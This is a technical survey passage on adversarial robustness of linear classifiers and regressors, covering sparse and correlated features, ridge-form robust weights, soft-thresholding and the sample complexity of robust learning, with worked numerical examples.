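### Weak signal, not noise

The conflict in this example comes entirely from the weak signal. If the 400 weak means were zero, the standard optimum would also use only the first coordinate, and the same classifier would minimise both risks. Adding 10,000 pure noise coordinates to the original example would not change any number in the table, because none of these classifiers would give them any weight.

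A coordinate causes a conflict between standard accuracy and robustness only if it helps on unaltered inputs and the attacker can erase or reverse its contribution. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models whose loss is linear in the features. In these models, the trade-off comes entirely from non-robust features that are also useful.

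Under an ℓ2 attack the same μ causes no conflict, because the standard and robust optima coincide.

### Two handwritten digits

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same division between strong and weak coordinates in real data. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s in MNIST, where each image has 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.2. For each pixel i, they computed the absolute value of the average of yxᵢ to measure its correlation with the label. A weight wᵢ can add at most |wᵢ| times this correlation to the average score, and the attack subtracts ε|wᵢ|. They therefore expected a pixel to help under attack only if its correlation was at least about ε.

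The trained weights matched this prediction. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels with very weak correlations, some of which may have arisen by chance in the training sample. The adversarially trained classifier gave no weight to pixels below a threshold set by ε. Its accuracy on unaltered training images was 94.05%, compared with 98.38% for the standard classifier.

The loss of accuracy on new images is less certain. The paper reports that the adversarially trained classifier is 70.05% accurate on unaltered test images and 74.65% accurate on attacked ones. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because accuracy cannot rise under attack when the attacker can leave an image unchanged.

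A further test used ordinary training but kept only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. Adding weaker pixels raised standard accuracy and lowered robustness. With only a few strong pixels, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. For a linear classifier, choosing the right coordinates in advance can therefore replace adversarial training, at least on an easy task such as this one.

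### Directions that cost nothing to defend

In these examples a coordinate is either strong or weak. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, studied a more flexible version called the block feature model. It uses the second type of data, in which the input x is normally distributed around zero and the label depends on a true score θ*·x, possibly with some label noise. The coordinates fall into blocks, and each block has its own variance, typical size of true weight, exposure to the attack, and strength of protection from adversarial training.

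They define usefulness as the average of y(θ*·x), divided by √d. Robustness is the same average after the worst allowed attack. The attacker may choose any δ with δ'A⁻¹δ ≤ ε², where the matrix A determines in which directions the attack can reach furthest. This gives

robustness = usefulness − ε √(θ*'Aθ*) / √d.

Two blocks can be equally useful but differ in robustness. Suppose one has variance 1 and the other 0.01. To contribute as much to the true score, the second block needs true weights ten times as large. An attack that perturbs both blocks by the same amount then changes the second block's contribution ten times as much. The second block is therefore less robust, like the 400 weak coordinates.

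Tanner and colleagues derived exact error rates for adversarial training in the limit where n and d grow in a fixed ratio, and simulations with d = 1,000 matched these rates well. If all coordinates belong to one block, adversarial training changes either risk by at most a constant times d/n, so it makes almost no difference once data are plentiful. Studying what adversarial training achieves on large samples therefore requires a model with more than one kind of feature.

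When features are divided into a robust block and a non-robust block, the choice of protection matters even with unlimited data. Protecting the non-robust block more strongly lowers the boundary error but raises the standard risk, so the robust risk can rise or fall. Protecting all directions equally worked well because the same penalty affects non-robust features most and robust features have a wider margin.

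Some directions can be defended without this tradeoff. When the researchers concentrated the attack on directions that were, on average, orthogonal to θ*, increasing the adversarial training budget reduced the boundary error to zero, and the robust risk fell to the standard risk. When they aimed the attack along θ* instead, the robust risk was lowest at an intermediate training budget and rose at larger ones.

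If θ* is sparse, the directions orthogonal to it include all the noise coordinates. When coordinates are independent, any weight a classifier learns on these noise coordinates is estimation error, so removing it improves robustness without reducing accuracy. Removing weight along θ*, however, also removes signal.

### Data with few underlying dimensions

In *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021) identified a condition under which the trade-off disappears. In their model, k hidden variables z generate all d coordinates of the input through x = φ(Wz), where W is a d × k matrix. The function φ applies to each coordinate separately and has a slope above some positive constant. The hidden variables follow the two-class Gaussian model with identity covariance. Let σ be the smallest singular value of W, which is the smallest factor by which W stretches any vector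 z.

For an ℓp attack with p ≥ 2 (p now denotes the norm), they proved that the boundary error of the standard optimum tends to zero as d grows if

ε d^(1/2 − 1/p) / σ → 0.

The robust risk of any classifier is at least the lowest standard risk, so the standard optimum then also comes arbitrarily close to the lowest robust risk. The same result holds for a second model, in which the probability of the label +1 increases with a linear score of z.

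The reason is easiest to see for balanced classes and x = Wz under an ℓ2 attack. The standard optimum recovers the score μ·z from the input, which has standard deviation ‖μ‖₂ within each class. The attack can move the score by at most ε‖μ‖₂/σ, or ε/σ standard deviations. A standard normal density never exceeds 1/√(2π), so the boundary error is at most ε/(σ√(2π)).

In one example, every coordinate has variance 1 within each class and W stretches all vectors equally, so σ = √(d/k). With d = 10,000, k = 10 and an ℓ2 budget of 1, the boundary error is at most 1.3%. Under an ℓ∞ attack, however, the quantity in the condition becomes ε√k, which does not depend on d, so extra coordinates give no additional protection. The condition then requires ε to be small compared with 1/√k.

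The contrast with the model of Tsipras and colleagues comes from the noise. If k = 1 and every coordinate is an exact copy of z, the average of the coordinates is also z. It has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, so an ℓ∞ attack moves it by ε standard deviations. If each coordinate has its own independent noise, the average has a standard deviation of 1/√d, and the same attack moves it by ε√d standard deviations. Independent noise therefore makes averaging many coordinates both very accurate and fragile. The example with 401 coordinates fits the latent model only with k = d and σ = 1, where ε√d is about 2, so the condition gives no useful protection.

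Low-dimensional structure doesn't make every classifier robust. Javanmard and Mehrabi showed that the boundary error of a classifier using only the first coordinate stays above a positive constant, no matter how large d gets. In the 401-coordinate example, the same rule was the robust optimum.

For x = Wz, they proved that ℓ2 adversarial training, without using W, produces a linear classifier whose boundary error also tends to zero under their condition. Weight in directions orthogonal to the data does not change the scores of the training samples but makes the attack stronger, so adversarial training removes it. The theorem covers only the boundary error and does not guarantee that the classifier is accurate.

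They tested the idea on artificial images generated from mixtures of low-dimensional normal distributions, which they had fitted to MNIST zeros and sixes. They then attacked the standard optimum for the generated data. For one sampled 6 at each latent dimension, the attack needed an ℓ2 change of 22.6 at dimension 1, 11 at dimension 10 and 7 at dimension 100. They designed the attacks against a separate neural network, so smaller changes might also have fooled the classifier. Tests on 1,000 images with a budget of 12 showed the same trend. They also cite estimates that real MNIST images have about 14 underlying dimensions out of 784, and CIFAR-10 images about 35 out of 3,072.

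### A bound without a specific data model

Results from particular data models may not hold more widely. Bahmani (2024), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, discusses the latent-structure result and warns that most models in this field have simple, often linear, predictors that are close to optimal. For classification, Bahmani proved a bound that holds for any data distribution and any classifier:

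standard risk + robust risk ≥ probability that an allowed attack can change the prediction.

If an attack changes the prediction for an input, at least one of the predictions before and after is wrong, so the input adds to at least one of the two risks. For the standard optimum in the 401-coordinate example, the left side is 9.2% and the right side is just under 9.0%.

The bound implies a conflict between accuracy and robustness only when every accurate classifier has many inputs close enough to its decision boundary for the attacker to push them across. It is compatible with Javanmard and Mehrabi's result because their condition ensures that at least one accurate classifier has few such inputs.

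Bahmani also considers linear regression with uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, and puts the largest tolerable ℓ∞ budget at the order of 1/√d if the signal-to-noise ratio is fixed. This limit holds for an accurate predictor when the true weights are spread evenly, but not when they are sparse. The general formula behind it uses the largest possible value of ‖θ‖₂²/‖θ‖₁², which is 1 and occurs when only one weight is non-zero. The calculation instead inserts 1/d, the smallest value, which occurs when all weights are equal in size. If one coordinate carries all the signal, the attack moves the prediction by ε times a single weight, so the tolerable budget does not shrink as d grows.

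## Noise coordinates that are correlated with the signal

When the noise is independent, the exact robust optimum gives noise coordinates no weight. But when a noise coordinate is correlated with a signal coordinate, the robust optimum under an ℓ2 attack may give weight to a coordinate that has none in the standard optimum. The published proofs cover only linear regression, but a short derivation extends the result to one of the two classification models.

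### Regression with a sparse rule

Suppose the input is normally distributed around zero with covariance Σ, and the prediction w·x should match a true score θ*·x. The vector θ* is zero on the noise coordinates. An ℓ2 attacker can move the prediction by ε‖w‖₂ in whichever direction makes the error larger, while the target remains the true score of the unaltered input. If s is the standard deviation of w·x − θ*·x, the mean squared error under attack is

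s² + 2√(2/π) · s · ε‖w‖₂ + ε²‖w‖₂².

The factor √(2/π), about 0.80, comes from the average absolute value of a normal variable. The whole expression increases with both s and ‖w‖₂, so the best predictor has the smallest possible s for its length. Minimising s² + κ‖w‖₂² for some κ ≥ 0 finds it:

w = (Σ + κI)⁻¹Σθ*.

Statisticians call this ridge regression. *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) proved that the robust weights have this form, with κ depending on the attack, and noted that Σ determines whether they are sparse. If the signal coordinates are uncorrelated with the noise coordinates, Σ splits into two blocks and the noise weights stay at zero. The paper's theorem on adding an ℓ1 penalty to adversarial training assumes Σ = I, so the signal and noise coordinates are uncorrelated there.

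In one example where sparsity is lost, two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and θ* = (1, 0). With κ = 1, which corresponds to a budget just above 1, the robust weights are about (0.47, 0.13). The second coordinate gets more than a fifth of the total weight, although the true rule does not use it. The errors at ε = 1 are as follows.

| Weights | Mean squared error, no attack | Mean squared error, ε = 1 |
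|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the true rule | 0 | 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0), the best using only the first coordinate | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| (0.47, 0.13) | 0.23 | 0.84 |

The second coordinate helps because it partly duplicates the first. Splitting the weight between them reduces the ℓ2 norm of w while preserving most of the prediction. A predictor that used only the first coordinate would need a weight of 0.52 to be as accurate as (0.47, 0.13), which has an ℓ2 norm of 0.49.

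The formula multiplies the part of θ* along each principal direction of the data by λ/(λ + κ), where λ is the variance in that direction. Here θ* is the sum of (0.5, 0.5), along which the variance is 1.5, and (0.5, −0.5), along which it is 0.5. With κ = 1, the first part shrinks to 60% and the second to 33%. The second shrinks more because weight along a low-variance direction contributes little to the prediction but lets an attacker change it just as much.

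Many correlated noise coordinates can together get more weight than the signal coordinate. Suppose there are 100 of them, and every pair among the 101 coordinates has correlation 0.5. With κ = 1, which now corresponds to a budget of 0.78, the signal coordinate gets a weight of 0.34. Each noise coordinate gets 0.0064, for a total of 0.64. This classifier's error under attack is 0.50, compared with 0.61 for the true rule.

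### How strong the attack must be

Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, showed that a weak attack doesn't change the best weights at all. The true rule remains optimal up to

ε = √(2/π) · ‖θ*‖₂ / √(θ*'Σ⁻¹θ*),

which is 0.69 in the two-coordinate example. Above this threshold κ grows with the budget, and from ε = 1.40 the best predictor has all weights equal to zero.

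The threshold exists because the true rule has s = 0. A small step away from that rule increases the middle term of the error in proportion to ε and reduces the last term in proportion to ε², so the increase dominates when ε is small. If the target is instead a noisy measurement of the true score, s can never be zero, and the same formula gives κ > 0 for every positive budget.

### Labels given by the sign of the score

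Xing, Song and Cheng leave classification to future work, but one can derive the ridge form for the second data model, in which the label is the sign of θ*·x. In this derivation, the label stays the same even if the attack moves the input across the true boundary.

Rescaling w does not change a classifier, so let w'Σw = 1. The score w·x then has a standard normal distribution, and two quantities determine the robust risk. It falls as the correlation between w·x and θ*·x rises, and it increases with the drop in score, ε‖w‖₂. The best w therefore has the largest w'Σθ* for its length. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, it satisfies

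aΣθ* = bw + cΣw

for some numbers a, b and c, with a and b positive. If c is also positive, w is proportional to (Σ + κI)⁻¹Σθ* with κ = b/c.

In the two-coordinate example, a budget of about 0.35 gives κ = 1 and weights in the same proportion as before, 0.47 to 0.13. These weights lower the robust risk from 27.4% to 25.0% but raise the standard risk from zero to 6.8%. At a budget of about 0.57, c reaches zero and the weights are proportional to Σθ*, or (1, 0.5). With larger budgets, the two weights become still closer to equal.

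Unlike noise-free regression, this model has no threshold. Turning w slightly away from θ* causes errors only on inputs near the true boundary, and the attacker can already make the classifier fail on nearly all of those. The turn therefore adds almost no errors under attack, and it reduces the drop in score.

The result depends on which attacks are allowed. If an attack must leave the true score unchanged, as Donhauser and colleagues require, the true rule is perfectly robust and there is no reason to spread its weight onto the correlated noise coordinates.

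### When the class means are sparse

In the two-class Gaussian model, the same correlation has the opposite effect. Let μ = (1, 0), again with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The standard optimum Σ⁻¹μ is proportional to (1, −0.5), so it already gives the noise coordinate a negative weight, which cancels part of the noise in the signal coordinate.

The ℓ2-robust weights follow from the optimal-weights theorem, w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z). The worst ℓ2 shift z points along w, so z = κw with κ = ε/‖w‖₂. Substituting this gives Σw = μ − κw, and therefore

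w = (Σ + κI)⁻¹μ.

With κ = 1, which corresponds to a budget of 0.55, the weights are proportional to (2, −0.5). The robust optimum relies on the noise coordinate half as much as the standard optimum does.

| Weights, up to scale | Standard risk | Robust risk, ε = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5), standard optimum | 12.4% | 32.8% |
| (1, −0.25), robust optimum | 13.4% | 31.5% |
| (1, 0), noise coordinate ignored | 15.9% | 32.6% |

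Putting weight on the noise coordinate cancels some of the noise and makes the score more reliable, but it also gives the attacker another coordinate to exploit. The best compromise keeps some of this cancellation. As ε approaches the length of μ, which is 1, the weight on the noise coordinate shrinks towards zero relative to the weight on the signal coordinate.

The two robust formulas are identical if μ = Σθ*. In both, increasing κ turns the weights from the standard optimum towards Σθ* or μ, whose entries measure how strongly each coordinate varies with the true score or the label. This vector is (1, 0.5) when θ* is sparse, so the attack adds weight to the noise coordinate, and (1, 0) when μ is sparse, so the attack removes weight from it.

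### ℓ∞ attacks

For regression, Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, extended the error formula to every attack norm by replacing ‖w‖₂ with the dual norm. They also showed that minimising the simpler expression (s + ε‖w‖dual)² gives an error at most about 11% above the optimum. A second paper with the same main title, by Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, proved that minimising

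s² + ε²‖w‖dual²

is also optimal up to a constant factor. For ℓ2 attacks this amounts to setting κ = ε², which is almost exact in the two-coordinate example. Replacing ε² with a smaller penalty gives predictors that are more accurate without an attack and, up to a constant factor, as robust as that accuracy allows.

For ℓ∞ attacks the dual norm is ‖w‖₁, which does not shrink when a weight is split between two coordinates. The weights (0.47, 0.13) have an ℓ1 norm of 0.60, compared with 0.52 for the equally accurate predictor that uses only the first coordinate, so the predictor that splits its weight is less robust.

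When labels follow the sign of θ*·x, only one coordinate carries signal, and every coordinate has variance 1, the true rule is the best linear classifier on both standard and adversarial risk at every budget ε. The standard deviation of w·x is at most ‖w‖₁, whatever the correlations, so the attack moves every classifier's score by at least ε standard deviations. The true rule attains this minimum and makes no errors without an attack.

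With several signal coordinates, moving weight from them to a correlated noise coordinate can reduce even the ℓ1 norm. Let θ* = (1, 1, 0), where the two signal coordinates are independent and the noise coordinate has correlation 0.6 with each. One unit of weight on the noise coordinate can replace 0.6 units on each signal coordinate, or 1.2 units in total. In regression, once the attack is strong enough to move the optimum away from θ*, the noise coordinate gets some weight.

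In the Gaussian class model with μ = (1, 0), an ℓ∞ attack can eliminate the noise weight entirely. The theorem gives weights proportional to

(1 − 1.5ε, −0.5 + 1.5ε)

for budgets up to 1/3, and to (1, 0) from there until ε reaches 1. The attacker reduces the mean of the signal coordinate to 1 − ε and gives the noise coordinate a mean of ε. At ε = 1/3, the second mean is half the first. With a correlation of 0.5, the noise coordinate then adds no information to the signal coordinate. At this budget, ignoring it gives a robust risk of 25.2%, compared with 28.2% for the standard optimum.

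### Stopping ordinary training early

Ordinary training can also put weight on correlated noise coordinates before it reaches the true rule. Scetbon and Dohmatob analysed gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, for regression with unlimited data. Starting from zero and using very small steps, the weights at training time t are

w(t) = (I − e^(−tΣ))θ*.

Training fits high-variance directions first, much as the ridge formula favours them. In the two-coordinate example, the weights at t = 1 are (0.59, 0.19), and the error under an ℓ2 attack with ε = 1 is 0.86, close to the optimal 0.84. As training continues, the second weight returns to zero. Scetbon and Dohmatob proved that for every ℓ2 budget, stopping at the best time gives an error at most 1.69 times the optimum.

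This guarantee does not extend to attacks that reach further in some directions than in others. In one of Scetbon and Dohmatob's examples, Σ = I, so stopping early only rescales θ*. Suppose, for example, that θ* = (0.1, 1) and the attacker can change the first coordinate by up to 10 and the second by up to 0.1, within an elliptical limit. The best stopping time gives an error of 0.91, while the weights (0, 1) give 0.04. Scetbon and Dohmatob propose training each coordinate at its own rate, chosen to suit the attack. For attacks with an elliptical limit, a version of this method that transforms the data to match the attack restores the factor of 1.69, even when the coordinates are correlated.

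## How many samples a sparse signal needs

A linear classifier trained on a finite sample puts weight on noise coordinates even when the noise is independent, which can greatly increase its risk under an ℓ∞ attack. In the example below, the simplest learning rule needs about a hundred times as many samples for low robust risk as for low standard risk. A small change to the rule makes nearly all of those extra samples unnecessary, but only because the signal is sparse.

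### Averaging the training samples

The simplest way to learn weights in the two-class Gaussian model is to average yᵢxᵢ over the n training samples. Multiplying each input by its label centres both classes on μ, so the average estimates μ. With Σ = I, each weight equals the true mean of its coordinate plus a normal error with standard deviation 1/√n. On a noise coordinate the true mean is zero, so the weight is all error, with an average absolute value of √(2/(πn)).

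Suppose nearly all of the d coordinates are noise. Together their weights add about d/n to the squared ℓ2 norm of w and about d√(2/(πn)) to its ℓ1 norm. The two risks are then approximately

standard risk = 1 − Φ( ‖μ‖₂² / √(‖μ‖₂² + d/n) ),

robust risk = 1 − Φ( (‖μ‖₂² − ε‖μ‖₁ − εd√(2/(πn))) / √(‖μ‖₂² + d/n) ).

The standard risk approaches its minimum once n is large compared with d/‖μ‖₂². The robust risk doesn't even fall below one half until

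n > (2/π) · ( εd / (‖μ‖₂² − ε‖μ‖₁) )².

With ten times as many noise coordinates, the averaging rule needs ten times as many samples to keep the same standard risk, but a hundred times as many to do better than guessing under attack.

For example, suppose d = 10,000, ε = 0.1, the first coordinate has mean 3, and all others have mean zero. The best classifier uses only the first coordinate and has a standard risk of 0.13% and a robust risk of 0.19%. The averaging rule performs as follows:

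| Training samples | ℓ1 norm of the noise weights | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 252 | 1.9% | 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 0.22% | 41% |
| 100,000 | 25 | 0.14% | 2.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 0.14% | 0.42% |

With 1,000 samples, the typical weight on a noise coordinate is only 0.025, compared with 3 on the signal coordinate. But by perturbing the almost 10,000 noise coordinates together, the attacker can lower the score by 25, while the average score for the correct class is 9. The averaging rule needs about 890 samples to reduce the standard risk to 2.3%, and about 90,000 to reduce the robust risk to the same level.

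An ℓ2 attack does not have this effect when Σ = I, because it lowers every classifier's score by the same number of standard deviations.

The same difference between d and d² appears in regression. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies an idealised problem with one signal coordinate of variance γ and d noise coordinates of variance 1. It considers predictors whose weights are combinations of the training inputs, as gradient descent produces when it starts from zero. Their lowest possible test error is about d/(γ²n), where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Nearly all of this error comes from weight on the noise coordinates. An attack that leaves the signal alone and changes the noise coordinates by δ on average can align its changes with those weights and move the prediction by up to about δd/(γ√n). Low test error therefore takes more than d/γ² samples, and low sensitivity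 to attack takes more than δ²d²/γ². With γ = 100, d = 50,000 and 100 samples, the test error is about 0.05, but an attack with δ = 0.1 can move predictions by almost 5, when the true targets have a standard deviation of 1. Reducing this movement to 0.5 takes 10,000 samples.

### Soft-thresholding the average

The exact robust optimum under an ℓ∞ attack soft-thresholds μ at ε. With 1,000 samples in the example above, applying the same operation to the sample average reduces the robust risk from 99.99% to 0.19%, within 0.003 percentage points of the optimum. It also reduces the standard risk from 1.9% to 0.14%.

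At this sample size the error in each noise weight has a standard deviation of 0.032, so a threshold of 0.1 is more than three standard deviations from zero. Only about 16 of the 9,999 noise weights exceed it, most of them by very little. Thresholding reduces the ℓ1 norm of the noise weights from 252 to about 0.13, while the signal weight falls only from 3 to 2.9.

Thresholding at ε works here because ε is close to the largest error that chance produces. Among d independent errors with standard deviation 1/√n, the largest is usually a little below

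√(2 log d / n),

where log is the natural logarithm. This noise level is 0.136 in the example, slightly above ε, which is why a few noise coordinates survive. The budget overtakes it at n = 2 log d / ε², or about 1,840 samples. With ten times as many coordinates that number rises only to 2,300.

If ε is far below the noise level, thresholding at ε leaves much of the noise in place. With 1,000 samples and ε = 0.02, more than half of the noise coordinates keep some weight, and the robust risk is 2.5%, compared with an optimum of 0.14%. The rule does worse against this attack than against one five times as strong, because a smaller ε lowers the threshold.

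The remedy is to threshold twice, first at the noise level to remove weights that arise by chance and then at ε to adjust for the attack. This reduces the robust risk for ε = 0.02 to 0.14%. Even ten training samples would be enough in this example, because the noise level would then be 1.36, still below the signal coordinate's mean of 3.

Weaker signal coordinates need more samples. Suppose 100 coordinates each have a mean of 0.3, which gives μ the same length as before. The noise level drops below 0.3 only after about 200 samples. With 1,000 samples and ε = 0.1, soft-thresholding at ε gives a robust risk of 2.45%, while the optimum is 2.28%. Most of this difference comes from random errors in the 100 signal weights, which thresholding cannot remove.

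### When no learning rule can close the gap

If the signal is not sparse, robust learning can need many more samples with any method. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for a Gaussian model where all d coordinates carry signal. The mean vector has length √d, so a typical entry is about 1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of up to c·d^(1/4) for a small constant c. As d grows, each coordinate becomes less informative on its own, but together they identify the class more reliably.

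One training sample (x, y) is enough for a standard risk of at most 1%. With the weight vector w = yx, the average score for the correct class is about d. When σ is large, the standard deviation of the score is about σ²√d, which is at most c²d. The average is therefore at least 1/c² standard deviations above zero, regardless of d.

Under an ℓ∞ attack with budget ε up to 1/4, the averaging rule reaches a robust risk of 1% with on the order of ε²√d samples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better. If the entries of the mean are independent standard normal draws and n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, any learned classifier has an average robust risk of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is close to the 1/2 of random guessing. For a fixed budget, 100 times as many coordinates therefore require roughly 10 times as many samples.

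The lower bound comes from an attack that removes what the training data reveals about the mean. After n samples, with n much smaller than σ², the best guess for each entry of the mean typically has size about √n/σ, and the largest of the d guesses has size about √(2n log d)/σ. As long as this is below ε, the attacker can subtract the vector of guesses from every +1 input and add it to every −1 input. What remains of the mean is independent of the training data, so the classifier's training doesn't help it. The attack works while n is below ε²σ²/(2 log d), which is of order ε²√d / log d. It uses one fixed change per class, so it also works against classifiers that the attacker has never seen.

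This attack fails when the mean is sparse. If the learner knows that most entries are zero, its best guess is zero or nearly zero for most coordinates and large for the few that stand out. An attacker with a small budget cannot erase those large entries. In the earlier example, the attacker would have to remove a mean of 3 with a budget of 0.1.

The number of samples the averaging rule needs grows with √d in Schmidt and colleagues' model and with d² in the sparse example because the signal strengths differ. Relative to the noise, the mean vector in Schmidt and colleagues' model has a length of order d^(1/4), so the signal gets stronger as coordinates are added. In the sparse example, its length stays at 3, and additional coordinates bring only noise.

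Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model with binary inputs, inspired by the nearly black-and-white images of MNIST. Each class has a pattern of +1s and −1s, and each input coordinate matches the pattern with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is of order d^(−1/4). One sample is again enough for low standard risk. For low robust risk, linear classifiers need at least on the order of ε²d / log d samples, which is again √d / log d at the largest budgets the theorem covers. A non-linear classifier avoids needing these extra samples by first rounding every input coordinate to +1 or −1, which undoes any change smaller than 1. Soft-thresholding changes the weights instead of the inputs, so the classifier stays linear.

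Their experiments with neural networks fit the idea that robustness needs more data. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 47% of attacked test images, about 50 percentage points below its accuracy on attacked training images. The gap was small on MNIST. Other differences between the datasets, rather than a shortage of data, could explain this contrast. But on MNIST, a layer that rounds the inputs reduced the number of samples needed, as the binary model predicts.

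### The excess robust risk over all means

Schmidt and colleagues study how many samples are needed before a robust classifier is possible. Dan and colleagues study how fast the excess robust risk shrinks as the number of samples grows. Their plug-in method substitutes the sample mean μ̂ and sample covariance Σ̂ for μ and Σ in the formula for the robust optimum. If Σ is known to be I and the attack is ℓ∞, the method soft-thresholds μ̂ at ε.

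For an adversarial signal-to-noise ratio r, the distance between the classes after the attacker's best shift z, the excess robust risk of this method is at most of order

r · exp(−r²/8) · d/n.

Estimation errors in μ̂ and Σ̂ are of order √(d/n), but they increase the risk only by order d/n, because a small error in the direction of w has no first-order effect on the risk at the optimum.

Dan and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee an excess below order exp(−r²/8) · d/n, up to lower-order terms in the exponent. To prove this, they take any ordinary classification problem with signal-to-noise ratio r and move the means apart so that the attacker's best shift exactly restores the original problem. An algorithm with a smaller excess under attack would then also have a smaller excess on the original problem than the known limits for ordinary classification allow.

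The attack therefore leaves the factor d/n unchanged and acts only through r. When Σ = I, it multiplies the rate by roughly

exp( (‖μ‖₂² − ‖μ − z‖₂²) / 2 ).

In the example with one mean of 3 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, this factor is 1.3. Under an ℓ2 budget of 1, it is 12, and it can be exponential in d if both the budget and the length of μ grow with d.

Their simulation compares the plug-in method with the plain averaging rule for d = 50, Σ = I and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The first coordinate has mean 0.6, 1.1 or 2.1, and the other 49 have mean exactly 0.1. They varied n from 50 to 12,800 and averaged ten runs. As n grew, the excess robust risk of the plug-in method kept falling, while that of the averaging rule levelled off. With unlimited data, the averaging rule converges to the standard optimum, which gives weight to the 49 weak coordinates. By the risk formula, its excess robust risk is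 then 6.4, 4.1 and 0.6 percentage points for first means of 0.6, 1.1 and 2.1, respectively.

The lower bound of order d/n covers all mean vectors, not only sparse ones. It shows that some mean vector is this hard to learn, and weak coordinates with means close to ε are especially hard. In the simulation, the right weight for such a coordinate is zero, but its sample average exceeds ε about half the time, so it often gets some weight. A coordinate with mean zero gets weight only if its sample average is off by more than ε. With 10,000 coordinates and 1,000 samples, d/n is 10 and the general bound guarantees nothing, but soft-thresholding still came within 0.003 percentage points of the optimum.

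That calculation also assumed that the covariance matrix Σ is known. If Σ is unknown, the plug-in method needs more samples than coordinates, because otherwise the estimate Σ̂ has no inverse.

### A rate for sparse means

For classification without an attack, the effect of sparsity on the best possible rate is known. Cai and Zhang (2018), in *High-dimensional Linear Discriminant Analysis*, considered two normal classes with a shared, unknown covariance matrix, where the optimal weights have at most k non-zero entries. At a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, the smallest excess standard risk that a method can guarantee is of order

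k log d / n.

As the signal-to-noise ratio M grows, the rate is multiplied by about exp(−M²/8), the same dependence that Dan and colleagues found under attack. For k = 10 and d = 10,000, k log d is 92, so sparsity reduces the rate by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants. Cai and Zhang also constructed a method that attains the rate without knowing k. It finds the weights with the smallest ℓ1 norm that are consistent with the estimated means and covariances, within a margin of error that depends on each coordinate's variability.

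No one seems to have published the corresponding rate for sparse means under attack. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) reviews minimax results for attacked classifiers, including those of Dan and colleagues, but describes none specific to sparse means. The closest result is for regression. *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (Xie and Huo, 2024) proves that adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks can reach a prediction error of order k log d / n, which is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. But this is the error on unaltered inputs, so it does not bound the excess robust risk.

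One half of the missing result follows from Dan and colleagues' own proof. Let Σ = I be known, let μ̂ be any estimate of μ, and substitute it into the formula for the robust optimum. If μ̂ is accurate enough, their decomposition of the risk gives

excess robust risk ≤ exp(−r²/8) · ‖μ̂ − μ‖₂² / (√(2π) · r),

up to smaller terms. The sample average has a squared error of d/n, which leads back to the general rate. Soft-thresholding the average at the noise level gives an estimate with a squared error of at most about (k + 1)(2 log d + 1)/n, a classical result in statistics. The excess robust risk is then at most of order k log d / n for a fixed r, under any convex and symmetric attack.

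Whether k log d / n is also the best possible rate under attack is less certain. Dan and colleagues' conversion suggests that it is, because it keeps the optimal weights the same and so turns a sparse ordinary problem into an attacked problem with equally sparse robust weights. However, Cai and Zhang's lower bound is for a slightly harder problem, in which the learner knows neither the covariance matrix nor the midpoint between the classes, so it does not automatically apply when Σ = I and the means are ±μ.

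### Data with a gap between the classes

In the Gaussian model the classes overlap. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) argue in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* that many real tasks have well-separated classes, and they ask whether robust learning still needs more samples when some linear classifier makes no errors, even under attack.

Robust learning can require a number of samples proportional to the dimension d when even the best robust classifier has just enough margin to withstand the attack. In one family of such distributions, the maximum-margin classifier trained on n samples has a standard risk of order 1/n, independent of d. Yet for every learning algorithm, at least one distribution in the family leads to an expected robust risk of at least a constant times d/n. This holds for every ℓp attack with p > 1, including ℓ∞. A classifier with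 just enough margin has to place its boundary accurately in every direction, and only samples close to the margin show where the boundary should go, whereas an ordinary classifier can be tilted slightly without making many errors.

A different bound applies when the classes are further apart than the attack requires. If a linear classifier withstands a budget of ε + γ, Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an algorithm whose robust risk at budget ε is of order Δ²/(γ²n), where Δ is the largest distance between two inputs. The formula does not contain d, but Δ can grow with d when there are many noise coordinates. If each of d independent noise coordinates has a standard deviation of 1, two inputs are typically about √(2d) apart in Euclidean distance. Under an ℓ2 attack, the guarantee is then no better than order d/(γ²n), and it does not use the signal's sparsity.

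A more recent result appears to contradict these gaps. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that robust learning needs no more samples than standard learning in the worst case over all data distributions, up to constant factors. For linear classifiers on separable data, their bound on the robust risk is of order d/n. Their method trains robust classifiers on random subsets, each with about half the samples, and combines them by voting, so the resulting classifier need not be linear.

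Both findings can be true because ordinary learning already needs a number of samples proportional to d on the worst distributions. A gap can appear only where ordinary learning needs fewer, as on Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, where the number does not depend on d. Hanneke and Shaeiri's upper bound also shows that Bhattacharjee and colleagues' lower bound of order d/n cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. Hanneke and Shaeiri contrast their result with Schmidt and colleagues' proof that robust learning needs extra samples on a specific distribution.

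### Samples without labels

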